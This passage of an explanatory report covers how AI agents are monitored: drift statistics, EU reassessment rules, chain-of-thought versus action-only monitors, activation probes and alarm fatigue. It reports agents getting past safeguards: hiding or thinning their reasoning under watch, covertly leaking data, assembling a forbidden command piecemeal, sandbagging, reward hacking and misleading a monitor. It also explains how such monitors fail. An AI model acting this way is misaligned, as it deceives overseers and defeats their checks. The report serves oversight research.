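where p_old and p_new are the true pass rates and δ is the largest drop the tester will accept. The verdict is inconclusive when there are too few runs to tell.

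Suppose the old version passes 90% of runs and the new one 80%. The uncertainty depends on the number of runs, *n*, of each version. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the fall is

(p_old − p_new) ± 1.96 × √[p_old(1 − p_old)/n + p_new(1 − p_new)/n]

| Runs of each version | Old version passes | New version passes | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 16 | From a 32-point fall to a 12-point rise |
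| 100 | 90 | 80 | From a 20-point fall to almost no change |
| 220 | 198 | 176 | From a 17-point fall to a 3-point fall |

With 20 runs of each, the new version could easily be better than the old one. A hundred seems just enough, but the table assumes that the observed rates match the true ones exactly. In practice, a test of that size would miss a true fall from 90% to 80% more than a third of the time, if the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. To reduce the chance of a miss to 10%, she needs

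n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 214

runs of each version. The number 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm and 1.282 to the 10% chance of a miss. Bhardwaj estimates about 100 runs, which is roughly right if the tester already knows the old version's pass rate.

If all 214 runs use one prompt, they measure the agent's behaviour on that prompt only. Testing 50 prompts separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce two or three false alarms on average even if the agent had not changed. An alarm on one prompt therefore needs to be confirmed with a fresh set of runs.

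Bhardwaj calculates that 100 runs of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents. Stopping each test as soon as the result was clear reduced the number of runs by 78% in his experiments. His 7,605 trials cost $227, about three cents each, so the savings may not carry over to long tasks. Comparing "fingerprints" of the agent's steps and tool use detected 86% of changes in a test where pass rates detected none, although an agent can change its steps without getting worse.

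Some outputs, such as advice, have no obvious pass or fail. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a method that gives a model the same questions many times under two system prompts, converts the answers into embeddings, and checks whether the average embedding differs between the prompts by more than chance would explain. The same comparison would work for two versions of a model.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a far cheaper way to detect whether a model has changed at all. They send it the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives to possible next pieces of text. Because these probabilities fluctuate slightly, the researchers average their logarithms over several requests and compare the averages from two dates. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the readings between the dates many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by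 at least as much as the original ones. In tests on open models, the method detected changes as small as one additional training step.

Researchers checked 189 access points to commercial models every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Checking one model hourly for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the access points they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, reveal the probabilities the method needs. The method also can't show whether a change matters to anyone, so it is best used to decide when to run more expensive tests.

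### Changes that an average hides

Suppose two versions of an agent each pass 90 of 100 test tasks. The new version might have fixed eight of the old failures and broken eight tasks that used to work. The pass rate is the same, but the new version is worse for a user who depends on one of the broken tasks.

A fault can also be concentrated in a small group of sessions. If 5% of sessions resume after a long break, and a bug cuts their success rate from 90% to 50%, the overall rate falls only from 90% to 88%. By the formula above, a tester would need about 4,200 runs of each version to detect that fall, but only about 20 of each if all the runs were resumed sessions.

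Sometimes the new behaviour is better for most people. If an agent stops showing drafts, users who found them tedious may be pleased, and their higher ratings could offset complaints from users who relied on the drafts. OpenAI acknowledged that a single default can't suit all 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. A supplier can report results for different groups, but it can't know every user's habits, so people with unusual or costly requirements need a few tests of their own.

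### Runtime assurance

Tests before a release can't cover what an agent will store or encounter afterwards. In Singapore in 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries reached a consensus on AI safety priorities that came with ten principles for managing agents. One is runtime assurance, which means checking that an agent in use still has the properties verified before its release, even as its memory and surroundings change.

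Under the principle, developers should check new information before an agent adds it to long-term memory, and save checkpoints so that someone can restore an earlier state. Organisations that deploy the agent should keep its sessions separate, decide how long it may retain memories, and set the thresholds at which someone intervenes. Cloud platforms should clear each session's state when it ends. Drift detection has to run continuously and independently of the agent, without relying on its reports.

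An independent monitor can still use the wrong reference. The sycophantic GPT-4o had passed OpenAI's review, so a monitor that compared its later behaviour with the approved version would have found no drift. Independence also doesn't settle which measures to use or where to set the thresholds, and there is little research to draw on. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and found only 14 that dealt mainly with whether an agent's behaviour remains acceptable over time.

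### Substantial modification in EU law

For some systems, a change in behaviour also raises the legal question of whether the system must be reassessed. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat it after a substantial modification. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a change after release counts as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

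If an agent that ranks job applicants chooses among tools listed in its documentation, and the provider tested and assessed this, the choice is anticipated behaviour and not a modification. If the agent retrains itself on recruiters' decisions and the assessment did not cover that, the change may be substantial. The hardest case is an agent whose notes on past applicants gradually alter its rankings, because nobody can say when it was modified.

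The European Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to product rules, has the same difficulty. Under its test, a software change is substantial if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It alters the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate.
- It changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.
- Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

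This works for a software update with a release date. It fits poorly when one installed agent changes a little every week.

Nannini and colleagues recommend saving dated snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies, comparing its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassessing the agent when the difference exceeds a threshold. They cite Rath's simulation as evidence that drift can be measured, but a statistical threshold can't determine whether the agent still complies with the law. A small change that disadvantages older applicants might affect compliance even if the average ranking stays the same, while a large rise in accuracy might not.

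Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers can't lawfully sell high-risk agents in the EU if they have no way to trace drift. When they wrote in April 2026, the duties for systems such as recruitment tools were due to apply from August. The law firm Arthur Cox gives the new date as December 2, 2027. Nannini and colleagues don't list ordinary coding agents among high-risk uses, so a change like the ones in Claude Code would not normally require a new assessment.

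## Whether monitors work when the agent's reasoning is hidden

A setting that hid reasoning in Claude Code made part of Stella Laurenzo's evidence of a decline harder to interpret. Many people who monitor agents have a similar problem, because they can log every command an agent runs but the supplier decides how much of the model's reasoning they receive.

### Four levels of access

| What the monitor can read | Who usually has access |
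|---|---|
| The full chain of thought | The model's developer, and some outside evaluators under special terms |
| A summary of the chain of thought | Customers, if the supplier provides one |
| Actions only | Anyone who runs the agent and keeps a log |
| Activations | Whoever runs the model itself |

Someone running an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal parameters, can read everything in the table, while someone renting a model over the internet can usually see only the agent's actions and perhaps a summary of its reasoning.

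*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two reasons why developers withhold the full text of a model's reasoning. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Several developers have still shared the raw reasoning of internal models, under agreed terms, with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

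Professional evaluators still get uneven access to models' reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research could read the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, for two days of testing. Apollo had no such access to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing during long simulated cyberattacks. A monitor that relied on them would have seen only the agent's actions for most of the session, and its owner might not have noticed. Even a complete summary can omit the sentence that reveals a problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a short generated explanation may not contain the same information as the full reasoning. OpenAI's comparisons don't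 include a monitor that reads summaries, so they reveal little about how well monitoring works with the access many customers have.

"Action-only" can also mean different things. OpenAI's action-only monitor receives the user's input, the agent's tool calls, the results of those calls and the agent's final answer. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. OpenAI's monitor therefore has more evidence, since an agent may admit what it did in its final answer.

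### Comparing monitors with and without reasoning

The best-known comparison is a March 2025 OpenAI study of coding agents that were reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly. *Truthgate* (2026) reports that a monitor reading the chain of thought detected 95% of the cases of two systemic hacks, while a monitor reading only actions and outputs detected 60%. These figures don't show how often each monitor flagged agents that weren't hacking.

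*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that the monitor was a weaker general-purpose model than the agent, so a user may not need the most capable model to check another one's reasoning. But when OpenAI trained an agent hard against the monitor, the agent kept hacking and produced reasoning that looked harmless. A developer who wants the reasoning to stay informative therefore has to forgo some training against what it reveals. A company that only uses a model could cause a milder form of the same problem. If it tries several system prompts and keeps the one that produces the fewest flags, it may be selecting for reasoning that looks good.

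Two hacks in one setting are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a broader set of tests that OpenAI now uses on its new models. An agent performs a task, and a second model answers a question about what the agent did. There are three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, the researchers change the agent's input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change affected the answer.
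- In a process test, the problem has only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor identifies the steps the agent took.
- In an outcome-property test, the researchers can check some property of the result, such as whether the code cheats, and the monitor predicts it.

The tests use a score called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two success rates. In terms of a monitor's false negative and false positive rates,

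g-mean² = (1 − FNR) × (1 − FPR)

A monitor that flags everything has a g-mean² of 0, and one that flags at random half the time has a g-mean² of 0.25. The score weights false alarms and missed detections equally and doesn't account for how rare unwanted behaviour is. The first stage of auto mode alone would score about 0.85 and both stages together about 0.83, even though the second stage makes auto mode practical to use. A higher g-mean² is therefore evidence that a monitor has better information, but it doesn't show that people would prefer its warnings.

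Guan and colleagues found that monitors with access to the chain of thought did substantially better than action-only monitors, and that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. The second finding complicates comparisons between models, since a model can score lower on monitorability partly because it writes less. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) treats this as a possible confounder in its comparison of two related models, one of which writes much less reasoning than the other.

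*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found action-only monitoring much weaker. Looped models run text through the same layers several times before producing the next piece, so they can do more computation without writing anything down. In one small model, action-only monitoring got worse on some tasks as the number of loops increased. Several of the model's final answers became shorter and no longer mentioned the cue that had influenced them, while the chain of thought still did. The researchers chose these answers as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is. The "action" in these tasks was only an answer to a question, whereas an agent that edits files leaves more evidence.

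OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published comparisons of monitors with and without access to the agent's reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, the companies use different tasks, conditions and metrics, which makes it hard to compare how much access to reasoning helps in monitoring each company's models.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran the tests on Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, and compared the results with those for Sol itself:

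| The monitor reads | Monitorability of Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Actions only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

Monitors that read the reasoning still had a substantial advantage over those that read actions alone. But the advantage was smaller than before, mainly because Astra often wrote less reasoning. OpenAI found that at the same reasoning setting, Astra's chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty.

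Some differences remained when the lengths matched. In one test, the researchers added a patient's opinion to a set of health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but in its chain of thought Astra justified them on apparently independent grounds. Yet Astra cited the opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did, so an action-only monitor had more evidence to use in the same test where the reasoning had become less informative.

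In impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly described it as a way around the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but Astra's description still leaves a user who wants to know about the workaround worse off.

Better action-only scores can also be misleading. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential financial figures. Sol hid them in acrostics and image data, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous comments in a web page's code. Astra's leaks were easier to detect because it hid the figures badly, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra was less inclined to hide them.

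Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out any reasoning, which makes its written reasoning less reliable as evidence. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra could solve half of the competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve half of those that take people 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that the estimate for Astra may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

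Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the chains were 750 to 1,250 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly. This chain of thought would have given a monitor no information about how Astra reached the answer.

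Astra's ability to hide its reasoning doesn't mean that it does so in ordinary use, and most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told it to. But in one test, just telling Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought made it write much less there. OpenAI had instructed it to attack a forbidden target, and Astra then carried out some of the attacks without writing any reasoning. A monitor that also received Astra's actions detected every attack.

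OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning for a hard problem inside innocent-looking text. If so, reading the chain of thought should remain useful for catching misbehaviour that requires a lot of written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes this as a general rule. It distinguishes several levels of necessity, because sorting tasks only by whether they need written reasoning is too crude to show when monitoring will work.

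The decline varies across developers. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models. But the company also found that Argon's reasoning was legible and that, after accounting for length, Argon could control its reasoning no more easily than Gemini 3.1 Pro could. Anthropic reported a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1's control over its reasoning.

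Less informative reasoning also makes it harder to measure whether a new model behaves better. OpenAI reran 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions with both Sol and Astra, and judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought. Sol received 73 flags for serious misbehaviour and Astra 34, a fall of 53%. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of that fall could come from missed cases. Astra also did better in other tests, which examined the models' actions. For example, Sol tried to get around a barrier such as an access error in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the 53% may overstate it.

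### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI was already monitoring the coding agents its own staff used, with full access to the agents' reasoning, before Astra. Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the monitor, which OpenAI made public in March. It used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the whole conversation, including the user's messages and the agent's chain of thought, tool calls and tool results, and to look for behaviour that seemed inconsistent with the user's intent or the company's security rules.

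The monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes after it ended, assigned a category and severity, and sent suspicious cases to people to investigate. At that speed, it could help employees find and repair damage but couldn't stop an action before it happened.

Over five months the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories, nearly all of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from employees deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest-severity alert. Moderate alerts occurred in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 trajectories, few enough for people to review.

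An agent that got an "Access is denied" error tried several ways around it, at one point building a forbidden command in small pieces so that no single step looked suspicious. OpenAI investigated, found that the developer's standing instructions had encouraged this, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor worked was that it flagged every case employees reported separately, as well as others they had not reported. This is encouraging, but it can't establish a false negative rate. If employees reported 20 cases and the monitor flagged them all, it could still miss up to about 14% of all mismatches, at 95% confidence, even if those 20 were a random sample. Tarre does not give the actual number of reports.

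Employees' reports are also far from a random sample, because people can't report what they never noticed. The comparison therefore mostly tests the monitor on mismatches that leave visible results, where access to the reasoning should matter least. OpenAI could learn more by running the same cases through a version of the monitor without the chain of thought, and by having people inspect a random sample of sessions that neither the monitor nor the employees flagged. The company acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure false negatives in ordinary use. The monitor got a perfect score on a separate sabotage test, but OpenAI considered that test easier than real work in several ways.

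A monitor also has to be running to detect anything. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has since said that its monitoring of reasoning would probably have detected the activity if it had been running. OpenAI later extended monitoring to all internal uses of Astra that involve tools.

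Since September, OpenAI has run a similar monitor on customers' use of Astra with tools, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A supplier can therefore check an agent's reasoning even when the customer can't read it. But the supplier also chooses the standard for judging the agent's behaviour. In the coding simulation, OpenAI defined serious misbehaviour as something a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. A monitor using this standard could let the agent send an email that a particular user wanted to approve first.

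### When more text makes a monitor worse

Anthropic tested what auto mode's classifier should receive, and found that more information did not always help:

| The classifier receives | Result |
|---|---|
| User's messages and tool calls | The version Anthropic released |
| The same, plus the agent's messages and tool results | Worse detection of overeager actions |
| Tool calls only | Fewest overeager actions missed, but blocked things users had plainly asked for |

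Anthropic suggests that the second result occurs because a shorter transcript is easier to read and because the agent's own words can influence the classifier's judgement. An agent that goes too far is usually trying to help, so its account of its actions tends to justify them. For example, an agent cleaning up branches might write, "These four are old and belong to the user, so it is safe to delete them." If the agent is wrong about who owns them, the classifier may repeat the mistake.

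The third result concerns authorisation. A command to overwrite a project's history on a server is the same whether or not the user asked for it. Without the user's messages, the classifier has to rely on general rules about dangerous commands, so it blocks such commands even when the user requested them. It also misses fewer unwanted commands, because it can't mistake a loose remark for permission.

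OpenAI found a related problem with a monitor that read only the agent's reasoning. In a test of whether the agent had obtained the consent it needed, the monitor made some of its errors because the user had given her approval in a later message, which the monitor did not receive.

Anthropic's finding about extra text is weaker evidence than it may appear. Anthropic published no figures for the alternative versions, and its set of real overeager actions contained only 52 cases, so a difference of a few actions could be chance. It also added the agent's messages and the tool results together, so we can't tell which did the harm. A tool result can be evidence for checking what the agent says. For example, a monitor can check the agent's claim that it owns a branch against the server's record of the owner, though an attacker might have planted text in that record. Tests by Ji and colleagues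 suggest that withholding such records makes monitoring worse.

The result is consistent with OpenAI's comparisons because the monitors had different jobs. In OpenAI's tests, the monitor mostly had to determine what an agent did and what influenced it, and the chain of thought can show both. Auto mode checks whether the user gave permission, which the agent's reasoning cannot grant. The agent's messages also differ from its chain of thought. For example, an agent might reason that a deletion is risky but tell the user only that it is tidying up.

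An agent's reasoning can still mislead a monitor that sees both the reasoning and the actions. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra switched on a model that nobody was monitoring and described the change as a permitted, narrow test. The monitor, which saw both, accepted that description. Davies and Bearman propose that developers include biased reasoning in their comparisons to measure when access to reasoning makes a monitor worse.

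Anthropic regards checks on actions and checks on reasoning as complementary. A monitor that reads only actions can block a deletion however reasonable the agent makes it sound, and a monitor that reads reasoning can detect a bad plan while each action still looks normal. Keeping the two monitors separate prevents a persuasive explanation from affecting both.

### Reading activations

A monitor can also bypass the text and read the model's activations. The usual tool is a linear probe, a small formula that turns activations into a probability. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses

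score = σ(*u* · *x* + *c*)

where *x* is a list of activations, *u* contains a weight for each of them, *c* is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. In a toy model with two activations, *x* = (2, −1), *u* = (1.5, 0.5) and *c* = −1 give σ(1.5), or about 0.82. The researchers choose the weights by fitting the formula to trajectories already labelled safe or unsafe. They found that activations revealed the risk in a trajectory more reliably than the written verdicts of guard models, which are language models that check for harmful content.

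Probes require little extra compute because they use activations that the agent's model computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which probes detected high-stakes interactions and deception, often earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read text.

An early method for agents looked at how activations change. *Get my drift?* (2024), by Abdelnabi and colleagues, uses "task drift" for a model's departure from the user's task after it reads outside text that contains unwanted instructions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page says to send her contacts to a stranger. The method records the activations after the model has processed the request, records them again after it has processed the page, and calculates

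change = activations after the request and the page − activations after the request alone

A classifier then judges whether the change looks like the result of a new instruction. This worked on six models without altering them, including on kinds of attack that were not in the training data. But task drift in this sense can happen in a single step, so the results don't show whether the method would detect a mismatch that grows slowly over a session.

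Detecting an instruction is also different from detecting whether the agent obeyed it. *DriftNet* (2026) describes probes that predicted whether eight models had been exposed to planted instructions, with an AUROC above 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe for exposure would flag an agent that read a malicious instruction and ignored it, even though the agent did nothing wrong. A later type of probe is therefore designed to separate the attacks a model would resist from those that would succeed.

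*DriftNet* also cites a warning that a nearly perfect AUROC can come from an accidental feature of the data. For example, if every attack in a training set is written as a command and every harmless page as a description, a probe may learn only to recognise commands, and would then flag a harmless recipe because its steps are written as commands.

#### The assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looks for changes over whole conversations. The axis is a direction among the model's activations that corresponds to its usual character as a helpful assistant. At each turn, the researchers averaged the activations from the middle layers and measured how far they pointed along this direction:

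position = (average activations · axis) ÷ |axis|

A falling value means the model is moving away from its usual character. In the case studies, this happened when a user sent a single prompt designed to produce bad behaviour, when a user gradually escalated, and when the subject of a conversation caused the drift without anyone intending it. In the last group, models reinforced delusional beliefs and encouraged isolation and suicidal thoughts. Replaying the conversations with a limit on how far the activations could move, a method called activation capping, reduced the harmful behaviour.

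This method comes closer to measuring drift over a session than detecting a planted instruction does, and it needs no earlier session as a reference. But the case studies used people or models imitating users, and they measured the model's character rather than an intention. The shopkeeper's agent could start promising refunds while staying as polite and helpful as before, so the axis might not register the change. A user who asks for a story told by a villain wants the model to leave its usual character, so flagging this would be a false alarm.

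#### Later probes and their limits

A probe's accuracy depends on when it takes its reading. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracked probe scores through a model's reasoning and found that a score from a single token was unstable and barely separated harmful cases from harmless ones. Probes that pooled readings over the whole chain of thought reached an average AUROC of 91.9%. Taking the highest reading separated the cases most clearly, but a running maximum, like the Intent Drift Score, can never fall. These probes measured harm, so they could miss an agent doing something harmless that its user doesn't want.

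*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) trained probes to detect ordinary mistakes in tool calls. Probes on the middle layers also recognised kinds of error that were missing from their training data, which suggests that those layers contain some general information about whether a call is correct. The probes' performance varied with the layer, the model's size and how the developer had trained the model after its initial training on text. A monitor's owner should therefore test a probe again whenever the model changes.

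A probe outputs a number, but the user may want an explanation. LatentQA, a method in the dissertation *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, trains a second model to answer, in ordinary language, questions about an agent's activations, such as what goal the agent seems to be pursuing. The dissertation reports that LatentQA outperformed existing probes, but even a fluent answer needs checking because the second model can make mistakes.

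All these methods need access to the model while it is running, so most customers of hosted models can't use them. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) raises a second objection, that methods such as Abdelnabi and colleagues' measure drift only from the task in the current request and so don't cover a lasting role, such as a support agent's duty to follow a company's refund policy.

Both limits are easier for the agent's developer to overcome, and OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading Astra's reasoning. But better access would not remove a third limit, which is that activations contain the agent's understanding of the task, and that understanding may be mistaken. When the developer in Tang and colleagues' study asked for pagination and got infinite scrolling, the agent may have been fully confident that it was right, in which case a probe for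 deception or uncertainty would have found neither.

### Which mismatches show up where

What an action-only monitor misses depends on the kind of mismatch:

| Mismatch | Visible in actions | Visible in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated rule | Usually, if the monitor has the rule | Often, but seldom needed |
| Using access the user did not grant | Usually, if the monitor knows what she granted | Often |
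| Cheating on tests | Often | More often |
| Holding back effort on purpose | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Sincere mistake in diagnosis | Sometimes, from the result | Only if the monitor can spot the error |
| Wrong reading of a vague request | Sometimes | The agent's reading, but not the user's |
| Unspoken change in what the user wants | No | No |
| User's false belief about the agent | No | No |

Broken rules were the most common form of mismatch in Tang and colleagues' coding sessions, and customers can spot them without access to the agent's reasoning. The same is true of much unauthorised access. In OpenAI's coding simulation, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI found such cases through the chain of thought, but a monitor with only the request and the commands could have flagged this one.

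Actions are less informative when the same behaviour could have several causes. An agent might fail to fix a bug because the bug is hard or because it is deliberately holding back, and its commands could be identical in either case. OpenAI tested this by telling models to answer some questions wrongly. A general monitor that read everything the agent produced flagged almost none of these answers. A monitor that looked for deliberate failure in the chain of thought detected nearly all of Sol's wrong answers, even when the models were told to hide it, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Access to reasoning helps detect deliberate failure only if the monitor looks for it and the agent writes down its intention.

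Honest mistakes can be just as hard to detect. *Cadence* (2026) reports a test of LivePlan, the monitor that checks a coding agent's steps against fixed patterns. The agent failed 152 of 300 tasks, and the monitor never stepped in during 35 of those failures. In these cases the agent's steps looked normal, but it had located the wrong part of the code, written a faulty repair, or fixed only part of the problem. The researchers conclude that rules can hardly detect such errors without inspecting the agent's reasoning. Reading the reasoning would help when the logic has a visible gap. But an agent that misunderstands the code can give a coherent explanation of the wrong repair, so running more tests may catch more of these errors than reading the reasoning would.

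If a request is vague, the chain of thought can show how the agent has interpreted it. If the agent writes "the user probably wants the remote branches gone too", the monitor can check this with the user before the agent deletes any. A monitor that sees only actions would have to wait for the first command that affects the server.

No level of access to an agent helps when the missing information is in the user's head, as with the traveller who would now pay for a direct flight or the man who thinks his agent saves emails as drafts. Each agent's reasoning could accurately describe what it is about to do without revealing that this differs from what the user wants or expects. Often the only way to find out what a user now wants or believes is to ask.

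## How warnings reach users and how users respond

Users have to stop and think about each question or warning they receive. If most warnings are false, users may start dismissing them unread, and then even an accurate monitor prevents little harm. Researchers have studied this problem in drivers, air traffic controllers and doctors, and Anthropic has published data on what people do when Claude Code asks for permission.

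### Why most flags are false

By Anthropic's figures, auto mode catches 83% of overeager actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of acceptable tool calls. Even with these rates, most of its flags are false if unwanted calls are rare enough:

| Unwanted calls | Share of flags that are correct | False flags for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 48 |

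Catching more unwanted calls would hardly raise the share of flags that are correct. In the last row, catching all of them would raise it only from 2.0% to 2.4%. To make half the flags correct, the monitor's designers would have to cut false alarms from 0.4% of acceptable calls to about 0.008%, or one in 12,000.

Auto mode is nearly always right when it allows a call. If one in 1,000 calls is unwanted, only about one in 5,900 allowed calls is unwanted. Users therefore see many false flags but very few unwanted calls that auto mode missed.

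The number of flags doesn't show much about how many are correct. Anthropic reports that since mid-May 2026 auto mode has blocked something in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 acceptable calls has a 10% chance of at least one false block.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

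*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes the same problem in cars. Collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false, even if the system is sensitive and has a low false positive rate. The paper also notes that drivers dislike false warnings.

Designers often set a low alarm threshold so that the system misses few dangerous events, and they accept many false alarms in return. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach. Operators may then trust the alarms less and respond to them more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Auto mode's first stage follows the fail-safe approach, but its second stage removes most of the false alarms before they reach the agent or the user.

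The effect doesn't appear everywhere. Air traffic controllers work with alerts that are often false:

- In an airspace over West Africa, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024).
- Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route were a nuisance.
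- Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 conflict alerts and found that 47% were false.

Wickens's team found no cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts responded to true ones at least as often and as quickly as controllers elsewhere, and many had acted before the alert sounded. They were already following the traffic, which probably helped them judge an alert quickly. Someone who has left an agent running hasn't been following its work, so they don't have that knowledge to check a warning against.

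A recent driving experiment had a less encouraging result. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) showed dashcam clips to 46 drivers, who had to report which side of the screen a hazard was on. A beep made them faster, even though a fifth of the hazards came without one. Another 48 drivers then saw clips that did not always contain a hazard, so some beeps were false. The benefit disappeared, both for drivers whose beeps were right half the time and for those whose were right 80% of the time.

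Warnings that are right 80% of the time are far more reliable than auto mode's flags would be in the last two rows of the table. But these drivers were already watching the screen and locating about 93% of the hazards, so a beep could help them only a little. Song and Wolfe also cite analyses of police records in which collision warnings reduced crashes on real roads, so a system can still be worth having even if most of its alarms are false.

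Users may also respond differently to different kinds of false alarm. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee distinguish random alarms, which the driver can't explain, from unnecessary ones, which respond to something the system treats as a hazard but the driver does not. A user who asks a coding agent for a force-push can see why a monitor would flag it, but if the monitor flags a command that lists files, she may conclude that the monitor is broken.

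People can also trust a monitor too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong, and a user may treat the absence of a warning as a suggestion to continue. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* describes an experiment in which 88 people used a flight simulator with an imperfect alarm system. The system's reliability affected whether people acted on an alarm when it was prone to false alarms, and whether they trusted the absence of an alarm when it was prone to misses. Users of auto mode seldom see a miss, so they have little reason to doubt the monitor when it gives no warning.

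#### Repeated alerts in clinics

Doctors dismiss between 49% and 96% of the alerts their software raises about drug interactions and overdue tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 112 clinicians in and around New York to test two explanations. The first is that clinicians grow used to an alert, in which case they should accept it less often as the months pass. The second is that they are overloaded, in which case they should accept fewer alerts when they receive more of them at once or when many are repeats.

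The data supported the overload explanation. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood that a clinician would accept a given reminder, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders with a 10% drop. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily, and clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. Reminders were not assigned at random, so patients who trigger many of them may differ in other ways. Still, the results suggest that designers of monitors should first remove repeated warnings, such as a new prompt each time an agent retries a command the user has already refused.

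### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands by reflex.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users are reviewing carelessly. If one command in 1,000 is unwanted, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so users who reject 3% are also rejecting acceptable commands. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* similarly notes that a nurse who overrides a medical alert may be tired, but may also know about an exception or have already seen the same message.

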